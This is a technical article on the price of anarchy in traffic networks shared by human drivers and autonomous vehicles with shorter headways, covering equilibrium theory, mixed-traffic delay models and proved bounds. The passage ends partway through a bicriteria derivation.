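# The Price of Anarchy in Traffic Shared by Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles with Shorter Headways

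## Selfish routing, the price of anarchy and vehicle headways

The price of anarchy measures how much a group loses when each member acts alone instead of following a common plan. In road traffic, it is the total travel time when each driver picks the fastest available route, divided by the lowest total a planner could achieve by choosing the routes. A value of 1 means that a planner could not improve on the drivers' own choices, while a value of 4/3 means that drivers spend a third more time on the road than they need to.

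Economists and traffic engineers have known for about a century that selfish routing can produce worse traffic than a planner could arrange. The computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed measuring this gap as a ratio, the price of anarchy, in 1999. Over the next few years, others worked out how large the ratio can get on roads where every vehicle takes up the same space. Autonomous vehicles that follow one another more closely than people usually do take up less road than human-driven cars, which changes both the traffic that selfish drivers produce and the best traffic that a planner could arrange.

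### Flow, delay and two ways of sharing out traffic

In the standard model, a road network is a set of junctions connected by one-way roads. A fixed amount of traffic must get from each origin to its destination, and only the routes can vary. The flow on a road is the amount of traffic that uses it, measured for example in vehicles per hour. Each road has a delay function, which gives the travel time of every vehicle on that road at each level of flow. Delay means the whole travel time, including the time a lone car would need on the empty road (the free-flow time), and it never falls as flow rises. The delay of a route is the sum of the delays on its roads. The model treats each vehicle as a negligible part of the flow, so one driver who switches routes does not noticeably change anyone's travel time.

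Wardrop's *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952) set out two criteria for how traffic might divide among alternative routes. Under the first, all routes in use take the same time, and a vehicle on any unused route would take longer. Wardrop thought this quite a likely outcome in practice, since traffic should settle into a state in which no driver can gain by changing route. This state is now called the Wardrop equilibrium, or selfish equilibrium. Under the second criterion, the average journey time is as small as possible. For a fixed number of journeys, this is the same as minimizing total delay, which is flow times delay summed over all roads. The routing that achieves it is the social optimum. Wardrop conceded that drivers also care about comfort and the state of the road, which the model leaves out. In a hypothetical example with three routes, he found that the social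 optimum's advantage over the equilibrium was not very great.

Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten proved in the 1950s that an equilibrium exists whenever delay functions are continuous and never decrease. They also proved that, although a network may have several equilibria, each road has the same delay in all of them, so the total delay is the same too. The price of anarchy of a network can therefore be defined simply as total delay at equilibrium divided by total delay at the social optimum, as Roughgarden (2007) does in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*. The general definition uses the worst equilibrium, which makes no difference here but matters in richer models. If roads have hard upper limits on flow, for example, equilibria can differ in total delay. *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2004) constructs a small network with such limits in which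 the worst equilibrium has a total delay that is an arbitrarily large multiple of the optimum.

### Pigou's two roads

The smallest example of the gap comes from the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou. In 1920 he described two roads from A to D, with carts spread over them so that the trouble of driving is equal on both. He pointed out that moving a few carts off the crowded road might help the remaining carts there a great deal while barely slowing traffic on the other road, and that a well-chosen tax could cause this shift. According to *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013), Pigou meant the roads to illustrate a claim about industries with diminishing returns. The economist Frank Knight showed in 1924 that the claim was wrong, and Pigou left the roads out of later editions. Transport economists returned to the example in the 1950s to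 analyze road congestion.

Pigou's example had no numbers. In the modern version, one unit of traffic travels from s to t by two roads. The upper road is long but never congested, so it always takes 1 unit of time. The lower road takes time $x$ when an amount $x$ of the traffic uses it, so it takes no time when empty and time 1 when everybody uses it.

Selfish drivers all take the lower road, because it never takes longer than the upper one and is faster whenever anyone uses the upper road. Each journey then takes time 1, so the total delay is $1 \times 1 = 1$.

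Now let a planner put an amount $x$ on the lower road and the rest on the upper one. The total delay is

$$T(x) = x \cdot x + (1 - x)\cdot 1 = 1 - x + x^2 .$$

The total has slope $2x - 1$, which is zero at $x = 1/2$, where the total is $1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4$. The price of anarchy is therefore $1 / (3/4) = 4/3$.

No driver is worse off under the planner's arrangement, since drivers on the upper road still take time 1 and drivers on the lower road now take 1/2. It does not last without a planner, because any driver on the upper road can halve their travel time by switching. Drivers ignore the delay they cause to others. Someone who joins the lower road when its flow is $x$ spends time $x$ there and also slows the $x$ units of traffic already on it, which adds another $x$, so total travel time rises by $2x$. Drivers compare only their own time $x$ with 1 and keep joining until $x = 1$, while the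 planner compares $2x$ with 1 and stops at $x = 1/2$. In general networks, under mild conditions on the delay functions, the social optimum is the equilibrium that would arise if every driver counted the delay they cause to others as well as their own travel time. This result is the basis for tolls on congested roads.

### How large the ratio can get

*How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) proves that if every delay function has the form $qx + r$, with $q$ and $r$ not negative, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in every network, with any number of origins and destinations. Pigou's two parallel roads reach this bound, so larger networks can do no worse. Braess's network, from 1968, also reaches it. There, opening a short cut with no delay between two routes draws all drivers onto it and raises everyone's travel time from 3/2 to 2. The best possible routing does not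 use the short cut, so the ratio is $2/(3/2) = 4/3$.

Correa and colleagues later found a proof only a few lines long. Let $f_e$ be the equilibrium flow on road $e$, $x_e$ the flow on that road under any other routing of the same traffic, and $C(f)$ and $C(x)$ the total delays under the two routings.

First freeze all delays at their equilibrium values. Every driver is already on a fastest route at those delays, so rerouting people cannot lower the total:

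$$C(f) \le \sum_e (q_e f_e + r_e)\, x_e .$$

Next, $f_e x_e \le x_e^2 + \tfrac14 f_e^2$, because the square $(x_e - f_e/2)^2$ cannot be negative. Substituting this on the right gives

$$C(f) \le C(x) + \tfrac14 \sum_e q_e f_e^2 \le C(x) + \tfrac14 C(f).$$

Hence $\tfrac34 C(f) \le C(x)$, and taking $x$ to be the social optimum gives the bound of 4/3. The argument does not depend on the layout of the network.

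Congestion on real roads is nonlinear, and transport planners mostly model it with polynomials of degree 4. One example is the delay formula of the US Bureau of Public Roads, in which delay barely rises in light traffic but rises steeply as the road fills. Steeper functions make selfish routing worse. If the lower road's delay in Pigou's example is $x^4$ instead of $x$, selfish drivers still all take the lower road, for a total delay of 1. The planner sends only about 67 per cent of them there, which cuts the delay on that road to 1/5 and the total to about 0.465. The ratio of the two totals is about 2.15.

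That figure, too, turns out to be the limit for every network. In Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, the central theorem is that the worst ratio depends only on which delay functions one allows, and that two parallel roads suffice to reach it if constant delays are among them. For polynomials of degree at most $p$ with non-negative coefficients the worst ratio is

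$$\left[\,1 - p\,(p+1)^{-(p+1)/p}\,\right]^{-1},$$

which is 4/3 for degree 1, 1.626 for degree 2, 1.896 for degree 3 and 2.151 for degree 4. Roughgarden needed delay functions to be smooth and flow times delay to be convex. Correa and colleagues dropped both requirements, and showed that with hard limits on flow the bound survives for the best equilibrium.

The price of anarchy grows without bound as the degree of polynomial delay functions increases, so no single number covers all delay functions. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that, for any continuous, nondecreasing delay functions, selfish traffic has no more total delay than optimally routed traffic of twice the volume. For linear delay functions, the factor of two falls to 5/4. Guarantees that compare selfish routing with optimal routing of more traffic are called bicriteria bounds.

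All of these bounds are worst cases over every network, every volume of traffic and every choice of delay functions from the allowed class. A bound of 2.15 means that no network of that class has a higher ratio and that some artificial network reaches that ratio. It is not an estimate for any actual city. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2008), in *A geometric approach to the price of anarchy in nonatomic congestion games*, cite computations by Jahn and colleagues on several realistic road networks, where the largest ratio was 1.15. They attribute the difference to free-flow time, the time a trip takes on empty roads. Pigou's lower road takes no time when empty, so congestion makes up the whole journey. In Los Angeles, then the most congested city in the United States, a rush-hour trip took 1.75 times as long as the same trip on empty roads, so more than half of it was driving time that no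 routing could have removed. Correa and colleagues proved smaller bounds for networks in which free-flow time makes up at least a given share of the total.

### Headways, cruise control and platoons

Everything so far assumes that one vehicle is like another, and automated driving changes this mainly through the headway. BYU Transpolab's course material *Traffic Streams* defines headway as the time between the same point on two consecutive vehicles, such as the front bumper. It can also be stated as a distance. Headway determines capacity, the greatest flow that a road can carry at its normal speed. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so at an average headway of 1.5 seconds, 2,400 cars pass in an hour. University of Idaho material gives the same figure as the capacity of a freeway lane under ideal conditions, with wide lanes, level ground, no trucks and drivers who know the road. Halving the headway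 at the same speed doubles the number of cars the lane can carry.

Human drivers cannot safely halve their headway, or at least most do not. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) uses radar or laser sensors to measure the distance and speed of the car in front, and adjusts the speed to keep a chosen gap. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds radio communication, so a car receives information about what the vehicles ahead are doing directly from those vehicles. *Using Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) to Form High-Performance Vehicle Streams* (Shladover, Nowakowski and Lu, 2014) explains that the radio matters because, with sensors alone, each car can respond only to the car right in front of it. If each step takes 1.5 seconds, the fourth car in a line reacts to the leader's braking 4.5 seconds late, and this delay tends to turn light braking at the front into hard braking at the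 back.

By their account, communication could shrink the average time gap from about 1.4 seconds under manual driving to about 0.6 seconds. (The time gap runs from the rear of one car to the front of the next, so it is shorter than the headway, by about 0.17 seconds for a five-metre car at 30 metres per second.) In the simulations they review, lane capacity rises from 2,000 vehicles an hour to almost 4,000 when every vehicle has CACC. ACC without communication had little effect on capacity even when most cars had it, and some evidence pointed to a loss. Whether a self-driving car keeps a shorter headway thus depends on its particular system and settings.

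A platoon is a string of vehicles that follow one another at short automated headways. Shladover and colleagues reserve the word for tightly coupled vehicles that hold a constant distance, and call a looser line that holds a constant time gap a CACC string. Work on route choice mostly ignores the difference because it is concerned with how much road a vehicle needs. In that work, "autonomous" is shorthand for a vehicle that can need less road, even if a person is still steering it.

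### When some vehicles take up less road

Autonomous vehicles with shorter headways will probably share the road with human drivers for a long time, a situation that researchers call mixed autonomy. The delay on a road then depends on the mix of vehicles as well as their number. The short proof of the 4/3 bound no longer applies, because it uses a single number, the flow, both to determine the delay and to count the vehicles delayed. In mixed traffic, the delay depends on how much road the vehicles take up, while the total still counts vehicles. A planner can also reduce the total delay by sending autonomous vehicles to the roads where their shorter headways save the most time, but selfish drivers have no reason to sort themselves that way. *The Price of Anarchy for Transportation Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani, 2017) shows that the 4/3 bound does not hold under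 these conditions, although a weaker bound can hold if the difference between the two kinds of vehicle is limited.

Autonomous vehicles can raise the price of anarchy without making congestion worse, because the price of anarchy is a ratio and its denominator, the lowest possible total travel time, can fall. The same thing can happen on Pigou's roads without autonomous vehicles. With two units of traffic instead of one, selfish drivers put one unit on each road, every journey takes time 1, and the total is 2. The planner would put half a unit on the lower road and the rest on the upper one, for a total of 7/4, so the ratio is 8/7, or about 1.14. If the capacity of the lower road doubles, so that its delay is $x/2$, all drivers move onto it, every journey still takes time 1, and the total is still 2. The best total, with one unit on each road, drops to 3/2, so the ratio rises to 4/3. If the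 capacity instead grows by a factor of 2.2, the selfish total falls to about 1.82, but the ratio is about 1.25, still higher than the original 1.14.

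## How shorter headways enter the road-delay formula

The US Bureau of Public Roads (BPR) formula calculates the delay on each road from its flow and capacity. In mixed traffic the flow is easy to define, but the capacity depends on how many of the vehicles follow closely, and perhaps also on their order. Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani (2021), in *Routing for Traffic Networks With Mixed Autonomy*, derive capacity under two assumptions about which vehicles an autonomous vehicle can follow closely, then put the result into the BPR formula.

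### How much road the average vehicle takes up

A vehicle's spacing is the headway measured as a distance: its own length plus the gap to the vehicle in front. At a steady speed, the gap is the speed times the time gap. A five-metre car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) with a time gap of 1.5 seconds therefore takes up 5 + 45 = 50 metres of lane. With a time gap of 0.5 seconds it takes up 5 + 15 = 20 metres. In an hour, 108 km of traffic passes any point on the lane, which makes 2,160 cars at the long spacing and 5,400 at the short one. Capacity is thus speed divided by average spacing. (Lazar and colleagues also multiply by the length of the road. That is a constant for each road, and the coefficients of the delay formula can absorb it.)

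Suppose first that an autonomous vehicle can follow any vehicle closely, because its own sensors are good enough to track whatever is in front. Call this the any-leader model. Write $h$ for the spacing of a human-driven car, $\bar h$ for the short spacing, $v$ for the speed and $\alpha$ for the autonomous share on the road. The average spacing is a weighted mean, and the capacity is

$$m = \frac{v}{\alpha \bar h + (1-\alpha)h}.$$

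The order of the vehicles makes no difference here, since each vehicle's spacing depends only on its own type.

Now suppose that an autonomous vehicle can follow closely only behind another autonomous vehicle, for instance because it relies on radio messages from the car in front. In this autonomous-leader model, capacity depends heavily on the order of the vehicles. Pedarsani (2018), in *Control and Management of Urban Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, a report for the California Department of Transportation, gives the two extremes for a lane where half the vehicles are autonomous. If the two types alternate, no autonomous vehicle follows another and capacity does not rise. If all the autonomous vehicles drive in one platoon, capacity is the same as in the any-leader model.

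Lazar and colleagues assume an order between these extremes: each vehicle is autonomous with probability $\alpha$, whatever its neighbours are. A vehicle then takes up the short spacing only if it and the vehicle in front are both autonomous, which happens with probability $\alpha^2$. The capacity becomes

$$m = \frac{v}{\alpha^2 \bar h + (1-\alpha^2)h}.$$

With spacings of 50 and 20 metres and a speed of 30 metres per second, the two models give these figures for one lane:

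| Autonomous share | Any leader: average spacing | Any leader: vehicles per hour | Autonomous leader: average spacing | Autonomous leader: vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 m | 2,160 | 50 m | 2,160 |
| 20% | 44 m | 2,455 | 48.8 m | 2,213 |
| 50% | 35 m | 3,086 | 42.5 m | 2,541 |
| 80% | 26 m | 4,154 | 30.8 m | 3,506 |
| 100% | 20 m | 5,400 | 20 m | 5,400 |

When a fifth of the vehicles are autonomous, capacity is 14 per cent higher in the any-leader model and only 2.5 per cent higher in the autonomous-leader model. In both models, most of the gain comes when the autonomous share is already high. Even in the any-leader model, raising the share from zero to half adds about 930 vehicles an hour, while raising it from half to all adds about 2,300.

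In the autonomous-leader model, adding one human-driven car to a lane of autonomous vehicles uses 80 metres of road. The car takes up 50 metres, and the autonomous vehicle behind it needs another 30 because it has to drop back from 20 metres to 50. A single autonomous vehicle among human drivers doesn't save any road space.

Both models are special cases of a formula in Hussain, Ghiasi and Li (2016), in *Freeway Lane Management Approach in Mixed Traffic Environment with Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, which allows a different time headway for each of the four possible pairs of follower and leader. For randomly ordered traffic the average headway is

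$$\alpha^2 h_{AA} + \alpha(1-\alpha)(h_{AM} + h_{MA}) + (1-\alpha)^2 h_{MM},$$

where the first letter stands for the follower, the second for the leader, $A$ for autonomous and $M$ for manual. Their "conservative" scenario, with 0.45 seconds between two autonomous vehicles and 1.8 seconds in every other pair, is the autonomous-leader model. At a share of one half it gives about 2,460 vehicles an hour. If the mixed pairs keep 1.2 seconds instead, the figure is about 3,100. Half of all pairs are mixed at that share, so their headway matters a lot, and it includes something that neither of Lazar and colleagues' models allows to vary, namely how closely people follow an autonomous vehicle.

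Pedarsani tested both of the simpler models on one straight single-lane road in SUMO, a simulator that moves each vehicle individually, and found very close agreement. Because the simulated vehicles kept the headways that the models prescribe, the test confirms the averaging but is not evidence of how real vehicles behave.

### The delay function for mixed traffic

Let $x$ be the flow of human-driven vehicles on a road and $y$ the flow of autonomous ones. Lazar and colleagues take the delay of every vehicle on the road to be

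$$c(x,y) = t\left(1 + \rho\left(\frac{x+y}{m(x,y)}\right)^{\sigma}\right),$$

where $t$ is the free-flow time and $m(x,y)$ is the capacity at the current mix. Typical values are $\rho = 0.15$ and $\sigma = 4$, so a road whose flow equals its capacity takes 15 per cent longer than an empty one. Their theorems allow any $\rho \ge 0$ and any $\sigma \ge 1$.

In the any-leader model the fraction simplifies. The autonomous share is $\alpha = y/(x+y)$, and substituting it into the capacity cancels the factor $x+y$:

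$$\frac{x+y}{m(x,y)} = \frac{hx + \bar h y}{v} = \frac{h}{v}\left(x + \frac{y}{k}\right), \qquad k = \frac{h}{\bar h}.$$

The factor $h/v$ is one divided by the road's capacity with only human drivers. A mixed road therefore has the same delay as it would if it carried only $x + y/k$ human-driven cars. Mehr and Horowitz (2019), in *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State*, write the product of $h/v$ and $x + y/k$ as the human flow divided by the all-human capacity plus the autonomous flow divided by the all-autonomous capacity.

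With spacings of 50 and 20 metres, $k$ is 2.5 and an autonomous vehicle counts as 0.4 of a human-driven one. If the lane from the table carries 2,000 vehicles an hour, all driven by people, the delay is 11 per cent above free flow. If half are autonomous, the traffic counts as 1,000 + 400 = 1,400 human-driven vehicles, and the delay is 2.6 per cent above free flow.

The autonomous-leader model has no such fixed exchange rate. There the fraction works out as

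$$\frac{hx^2 + 2hxy + \bar h y^2}{v\,(x+y)},$$

so the weight of one more vehicle depends on the traffic it joins. The same 2,000 vehicles, half of them autonomous, have a delay 5.8 per cent above free flow.

For worked examples, most papers set $\sigma = 1$ and use the any-leader model. The delay is then a straight-line function $b + a(kx + y)$, where $b$ is the free-flow time and $a$ sets how fast congestion builds up.

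### Degree of asymmetry

The number $k$ measures how differently the two types use a road. Lazar and colleagues define the degree of asymmetry of a road as the larger spacing divided by the smaller, whichever type has the larger one, and the degree of asymmetry of a network as the largest value on any of its roads:

$$k = \max_i \max\left(\frac{h_i}{\bar h_i}, \frac{\bar h_i}{h_i}\right).$$

When $k = 1$, human-driven and autonomous vehicles take up the same space on every road. Pedarsani calculates a $k$ of about 2.4 from a capacity of 1,900 vehicles an hour for human drivers and a projected 4,500 for cooperative cruise control, and generally expects values between 1 and 4. Mehr and Horowitz use the inverse, $\mu = 1/k$, for each road.

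Asymmetry is one-sided if the same vehicle type takes up less space on every road, and two-sided if the type that takes up less space differs from road to road. Lazar and colleagues describe a plausible two-sided case, in which autonomous vehicles might keep shorter headways than human drivers on highways but longer ones on residential streets, to protect pedestrians. The distinction matters for the proved limits on the price of anarchy because the worst known examples are two-sided.

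Uniform asymmetry means that the ratio $h/\bar h$ is the same on every road. A network that contains both motorways and city streets is not uniform, even if every vehicle keeps its time gap everywhere, because a car's length does not change with its speed. At 30 metres per second, the cars above, with time gaps of 1.5 and 0.5 seconds, take up 50 and 20 metres, a ratio of 2.5. On a street where everybody drives at 10 metres per second, they take up 20 and 10 metres, a ratio of 2.

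### What the formula takes for granted

The delay formula assumes that vehicles are in random order and that each type has one fixed spacing per road, the one it keeps at the road's normal speed. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, give reason to doubt both assumptions. They fitted a car-following model to many recorded trajectories of human-driven and automated vehicles, separately for each pairing of follower and leader, and then simulated mixtures of the two. Automated vehicles lowered the flow that a lane carries at low speeds and raised it at medium and high speeds. On a motorway in normal use, this effect is in the same direction as in Lazar and colleagues' models. On slow streets it is in the opposite direction, so two-sided asymmetry may occur in practice. The simulations leave out lane changes, so their results are not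 conclusive either.

As in the standard model, demand is fixed, here separately for each type of vehicle. The formula omits any extra trips people make because roads are faster or because they have bought autonomous cars.

The model assumes that human-driven and autonomous vehicles have the same delay on a road, and that delay alone determines which road they choose. Equal delay seems reasonable for cars in the same lane at the same speed. The assumption that only delay matters would fail for trucks that choose a road partly to save fuel by driving in platoons there, which is the running example in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Potential Functions* (Farokhi, Krichene and colleagues, 2013).

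In the formula, the delay on a road depends only on the vehicles on that road. Pedarsani gives two everyday exceptions. A full road backs up onto the road that feeds it, and a traffic light that responds to demand gives one street more green time and the cross street less.

The formula also leaves out stop-and-go waves, in which a small disturbance grows as it travels back through a line of cars. Lazar and colleagues do not model the possibility that autonomous vehicles smooth these waves, which would make their model too pessimistic about automation. But the omission can also make the model too optimistic. In most of the conditions that Lyu and colleagues examined, pairs with an automated follower were more prone to amplify slow disturbances, and clusters of automated vehicles made the amplification worse. Clusters also raise capacity in the autonomous-leader model.

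### Why jammed roads have to stay out

The remaining assumption is that no road jams, meaning that traffic never becomes so dense that the flow starts to fall, as it can on real roads. In the BPR formula, delay always rises with flow and capacity is not a hard limit, so a road with the typical coefficients can carry twice its capacity with a delay of 3.4 times the free-flow time.

Traffic engineers plot flow against density, the number of cars per kilometre. *Altruistic Autonomy* (Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues, 2018) adapts this plot to mixed traffic. Up to a critical density, equal to one divided by the average spacing, all cars travel at the normal speed and flow rises in proportion to density. Beyond it, flow falls in a straight line and reaches zero when the cars stand bumper to bumper. Autonomous vehicles with short headways raise the critical density and therefore the maximum flow, but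 they don't change the normal speed or the bumper-to-bumper density.

Every flow below the maximum therefore occurs at two densities, one with free-flowing traffic and one with a jam. The free-flowing delay is constant. On a jammed road of length $d$ the delay is

$$d\left(\frac{\rho_{\text{jam}}}{f} + \frac{\rho_{\text{crit}} - \rho_{\text{jam}}}{f_{\max}}\right),$$

where $f$ is the flow, $f_{\max}$ its maximum, and $\rho_{\text{crit}}$ and $\rho_{\text{jam}}$ are the critical and the bumper-to-bumper density. This delay gets longer as the flow gets smaller.

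With human drivers only, the lane in the table has a critical density of 20 cars per kilometre and a maximum flow of 2,160 cars an hour. A free-flowing trip along 10 km of it takes 5.6 minutes. A flow of 1,080 cars an hour can pass at free-flow speed, with 10 cars on each kilometre. If 125 stationary cars fit on a kilometre, the same flow can also move at 15 km/h, with 72.5 cars on each kilometre. The trip then takes 40 minutes, 7.25 times as long. This ratio is about 20 at 540 cars an hour and about 120 at 108 cars an hour.

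Since there is only one road, no driver can gain by changing route, so both states are selfish equilibria. The best routing is the free-flowing state. As the flow approaches zero, the ratio of the delay in the congested state to the delay in the free-flowing state grows without limit, which is how Lazar and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy in this model is infinite. The proof also works with only one type of vehicle.

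The infinite ratio arises because the model takes the flow as given and leaves out how the road became full. It does not depend on automation or route choice. A lane with 108 cars an hour at walking pace or less satisfies the equations, but on a real road something would have to hold those cars up. Lazar and colleagues respond by restricting their theorems to roads below the critical density. That is a reasonable way to get a meaningful ratio, but it means the theorems do not cover a network in gridlock.

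Bıyık and colleagues keep jams in the model and compare equilibria with one another instead. In their example, drivers leave Beverly Hills by one of three roads, which take 25, 30 and 35 minutes when clear. In one equilibrium, the 30-minute road flows freely, the 25-minute road is jammed and also takes 30 minutes, and nobody uses the 35-minute road. In a worse one, the two faster roads are both jammed and take 35 minutes or more. They prove that the best equilibrium can be better than the worst by an arbitrarily large factor. Their results are for parallel roads, as are those in *Incentivizing Efficient Equilibria in Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2021), which uses the same diagram.

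### What goes wrong in the mathematics

Even with jams excluded, mixed traffic lacks properties that make ordinary selfish routing easy to analyze. For example, a road with more vehicles on it can have a shorter delay, which never happens with only one type of vehicle. If a road's delay is $3x + y$, where $x$ is the amount of human-driven traffic and $y$ the amount of autonomous traffic, one unit of human-driven traffic has a delay of 3, while two units of autonomous traffic have a delay of 2.

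The general property is monotonicity. Since both types suffer the same delay, it comes down to the condition that for any two routings, with total flows $f_e$ and $f'_e$ on road $e$ and delays $c_e$ and $c'_e$,

$$\sum_e (c_e - c'_e)(f_e - f'_e) \ge 0.$$

Lazar and colleagues show that monotonicity fails for two roads with delays $3x + y$ and $3x + 2y$, plus any free-flow times, where $x$ is human-driven traffic and $y$ is autonomous traffic. Two units of human-driven traffic and three units of autonomous traffic have to cross. If the human drivers take the first road and the autonomous vehicles the second, the delays are 6 and 6. If they swap, the delays are 3 and 6. Monotonicity requires the change in delay times the change in total flow, summed over the roads, to be nonnegative, but here the sum is $(6-3)(2-3) + (6-6)(3-2) = -3$. One more vehicle of either type still never shortens anybody's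 delay, and the proofs that bound the price of anarchy have to rely on that instead.

In ordinary traffic, the selfish equilibrium minimizes a single function of the flows, called a potential function, so it can be found by minimizing that function. Mixed traffic can lack such a function. Farokhi and colleagues proved that with two types of vehicle, a smooth potential function exists exactly when, on the roads that any two routes share, an extra vehicle of either type adds the same amount to the other type's delay. A road with delay $3x + y$ fails this condition, because an extra human-driven car adds 3 to the delay of the autonomous vehicles, while an extra autonomous vehicle adds 1 to the delay of the human drivers. Farokhi and colleagues also proved that an equilibrium still exists under mild conditions, which mixed traffic meets.

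Uniform asymmetry is an exception, because whether the condition holds can depend on the units used for costs. In the any-leader model with the same $k$ on every road, dividing autonomous vehicles' travel times by $k$ doesn't change which routes they prefer, since the times on all routes are divided by the same number. The extra human-driven car in the example then adds 3/3 = 1 to their cost, so the two effects are equal and a potential function exists again. If $k$ differs from road to road, no single change of units can do this.

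The planner's problem gets harder too. Total delay on a road with delay $kx + y$ is $(x+y)(kx+y)$, which is not convex unless $k = 1$, so a search that only moves downhill can end at a routing that is not the best. Suppose one unit of each type is divided between two identical roads with delay $3x + y$. If both types split evenly, every vehicle has a delay of 2 and the total is 4. The best routing puts all the autonomous vehicles and a sixth of the human drivers on one road, and the remaining human drivers on the other, for a total of about 3.83. Either road can take the autonomous vehicles, so there are two optima. Their average is the even split, which is worse than both, and this could not happen with a convex function.

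Finally, when the two types of vehicle keep different headways, the total flow on each road at equilibrium is no longer unique. When both types take up the same space, the equilibrium fixes that total, and only the split between types can vary. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives a similar result for autonomous vehicles that choose their routes partly for the common good.

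Mehr and Horowitz show this with two identical paths, each made up of two roads with delay $1 + x + y/2$. Two units of traffic cross, and half of it is autonomous. Write $x$ and $y$ for the human and autonomous flow on the upper path. The lower path then has $1-x$ and $1-y$, and the two paths take equally long when

$$2 + 2x + y = 2 + 2(1-x) + (1-y), \quad\text{that is,}\quad 2x + y = 1.5.$$

Every solution with flows between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium. At one extreme, the upper path carries a human-driven flow of 0.75 and no autonomous vehicles. At the other, it carries all the autonomous vehicles and a human-driven flow of 0.25, for a total of 1.25. Every journey takes 3.5 in all these equilibria, so the total delay is always 7.

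The total delay stays the same because the asymmetry here is uniform. Mehr and Horowitz prove in general that, in the any-leader model with uniform asymmetry, replacing each autonomous vehicle with $1/k$ of a human-driven one gives an ordinary routing problem with less traffic. Delays at equilibrium in that problem are unique, so the total delay in the mixed network is unique too.

Without uniform asymmetry, the total delay can vary as well. Suppose two units of human-driven and three units of autonomous traffic again use the earlier roads with delays $3x + y$ and $3x + 2y$, now with free-flow times of zero. If $x$ human drivers and $y$ autonomous vehicles are on the first road, the delays are equal whenever $2x + y = 4$, and the common delay is $4 + x$, where $x$ can be anything from 0.5 to 2. In the best equilibrium, all the autonomous vehicles are on the first road, where they can drive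 closest together, and the total delay is 22.5. In the worst, all the human drivers are on the first road and all the autonomous vehicles are on the second, and the total is 30. Mehr and Horowitz found the same kind of spread on a five-road network whenever the traffic included both human-driven and autonomous vehicles.

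## Proved limits on the price of anarchy

When all vehicles take up the same amount of road, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 for straight-line delays and 2.15 for polynomial delays of degree 4. These limits fail when two types of vehicle take up different amounts of road, and no constant can replace them unless the degree of asymmetry $k$ is also bounded. Lazar and colleagues showed this with a small network, then proved bounds that grow with $k$.

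### A network with an unlimited ratio

The network is a variant of Pigou's. The upper road always takes 1 unit of time. The lower road has delay $\zeta x$, where $x$ is the human-driven flow on it and $\zeta \ge 1$. Autonomous vehicles add no delay on the lower road, which is the extreme case of a short headway. The traffic consists of $1/\zeta$ units of human-driven vehicles and 1 unit of autonomous vehicles.

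Suppose everybody takes the lower road. Its delay is $\zeta \times 1/\zeta = 1$, the same as on the upper road, so nobody can gain by switching. All $1 + 1/\zeta$ units of traffic have delay 1, so the total delay is $1 + 1/\zeta$. Other equilibria exist, since the autonomous vehicles could just as well use the upper road, but the total delay is the same in all of them.

A planner would send the human drivers to the upper road, where they take time 1 as before. Autonomous vehicles then have the lower road to themselves and cross it in no time. The total is $1/\zeta$, and the price of anarchy is

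$$\frac{1 + 1/\zeta}{1/\zeta} = \zeta + 1 .$$

With $\zeta = 9$, selfish traffic has ten times the lowest possible total delay, and the ratio grows without bound as $\zeta$ increases.

The bicriteria bound of twice the volume also fails. In this network, a planner routing $a$ times as much traffic of each type would still separate the types, for a total of $a/\zeta$. This equals the selfish total only when $a = \zeta + 1$, so no fixed factor is enough.

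An earlier paper, Kapoor and Shin's *Price of Anarchy in Networks with Heterogeneous Latency Functions* (2014), gives an example in which the price of anarchy is infinite. It studies networks where several types of traffic add differently to delay, such as computer networks with priority classes. In the example, one unit each of two types of traffic, $x$ and $y$, has to cross on two roads with delays $xy + y^2$ and $xy + x^2$. If the $y$ traffic takes the first road and the $x$ traffic takes the second, both delays are 1 and nobody gains by switching. If the two types trade roads, both delays are zero.

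Both networks have a road where one type of vehicle causes no delay when it is alone there, while the other type does. Such a road has an infinite degree of asymmetry. Real vehicles all take up some space, so limits that hold for finite $k$ are also of interest.

### From frozen delays to a bound

Older results for several types of vehicle do not establish a general bound on the price of anarchy in mixed traffic. For example, Farokhi and colleagues bounded the price of anarchy for two types with straight-line delays, but only where the two types slow each other equally, which human-driven and autonomous vehicles generally do not.

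Lazar and colleagues instead adapted a method that Correa and colleagues had developed for ordinary traffic. Let $f_e$ be the total flow on road $e$ at equilibrium, both types together, and $c_e$ the delay there. Let $f'_e$ and $c'_e$ be the flow and delay under any other routing of the same traffic, and write $C$ and $C'$ for the two total delays. The first step of the short proof of the 4/3 bound, which freezes all delays at their equilibrium values, works for two types as well:

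$$C = \sum_e c_e f_e \le \sum_e c_e f'_e .$$

This is the variational inequality. The right-hand side multiplies the flows of one routing by the delays of another. Splitting off the true total of the other routing gives

$$\sum_e c_e f'_e = C' + \sum_e (c_e - c'_e) f'_e .$$

The last sum is the error from freezing the delays. Now let $\beta$ be the largest size this error can have as a fraction of the equilibrium total:

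$$\beta = \max \frac{\sum_e (c_e - c'_e)\, f'_e}{\sum_e c_e f_e},$$

where the maximum runs over all delay functions in the class under study and all pairs of flows. Then $C \le C' + \beta C$. If $\beta$ is below 1, this rearranges to

$$C \le \frac{C'}{1-\beta},$$

and taking the other routing to be the social optimum bounds the price of anarchy by $1/(1-\beta)$. For ordinary traffic with straight-line delays $\beta$ is 1/4, which gives 4/3.

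The same quantity gives a bicriteria bound. Suppose a planner has to route $1 + \beta$ times as much traffic of each type, with flows $f''_e$ and total delay $C''$. Dividing all these flows by $1+\beta$ gives a possible routing of the original traffic, so the variational inequality applies to it:

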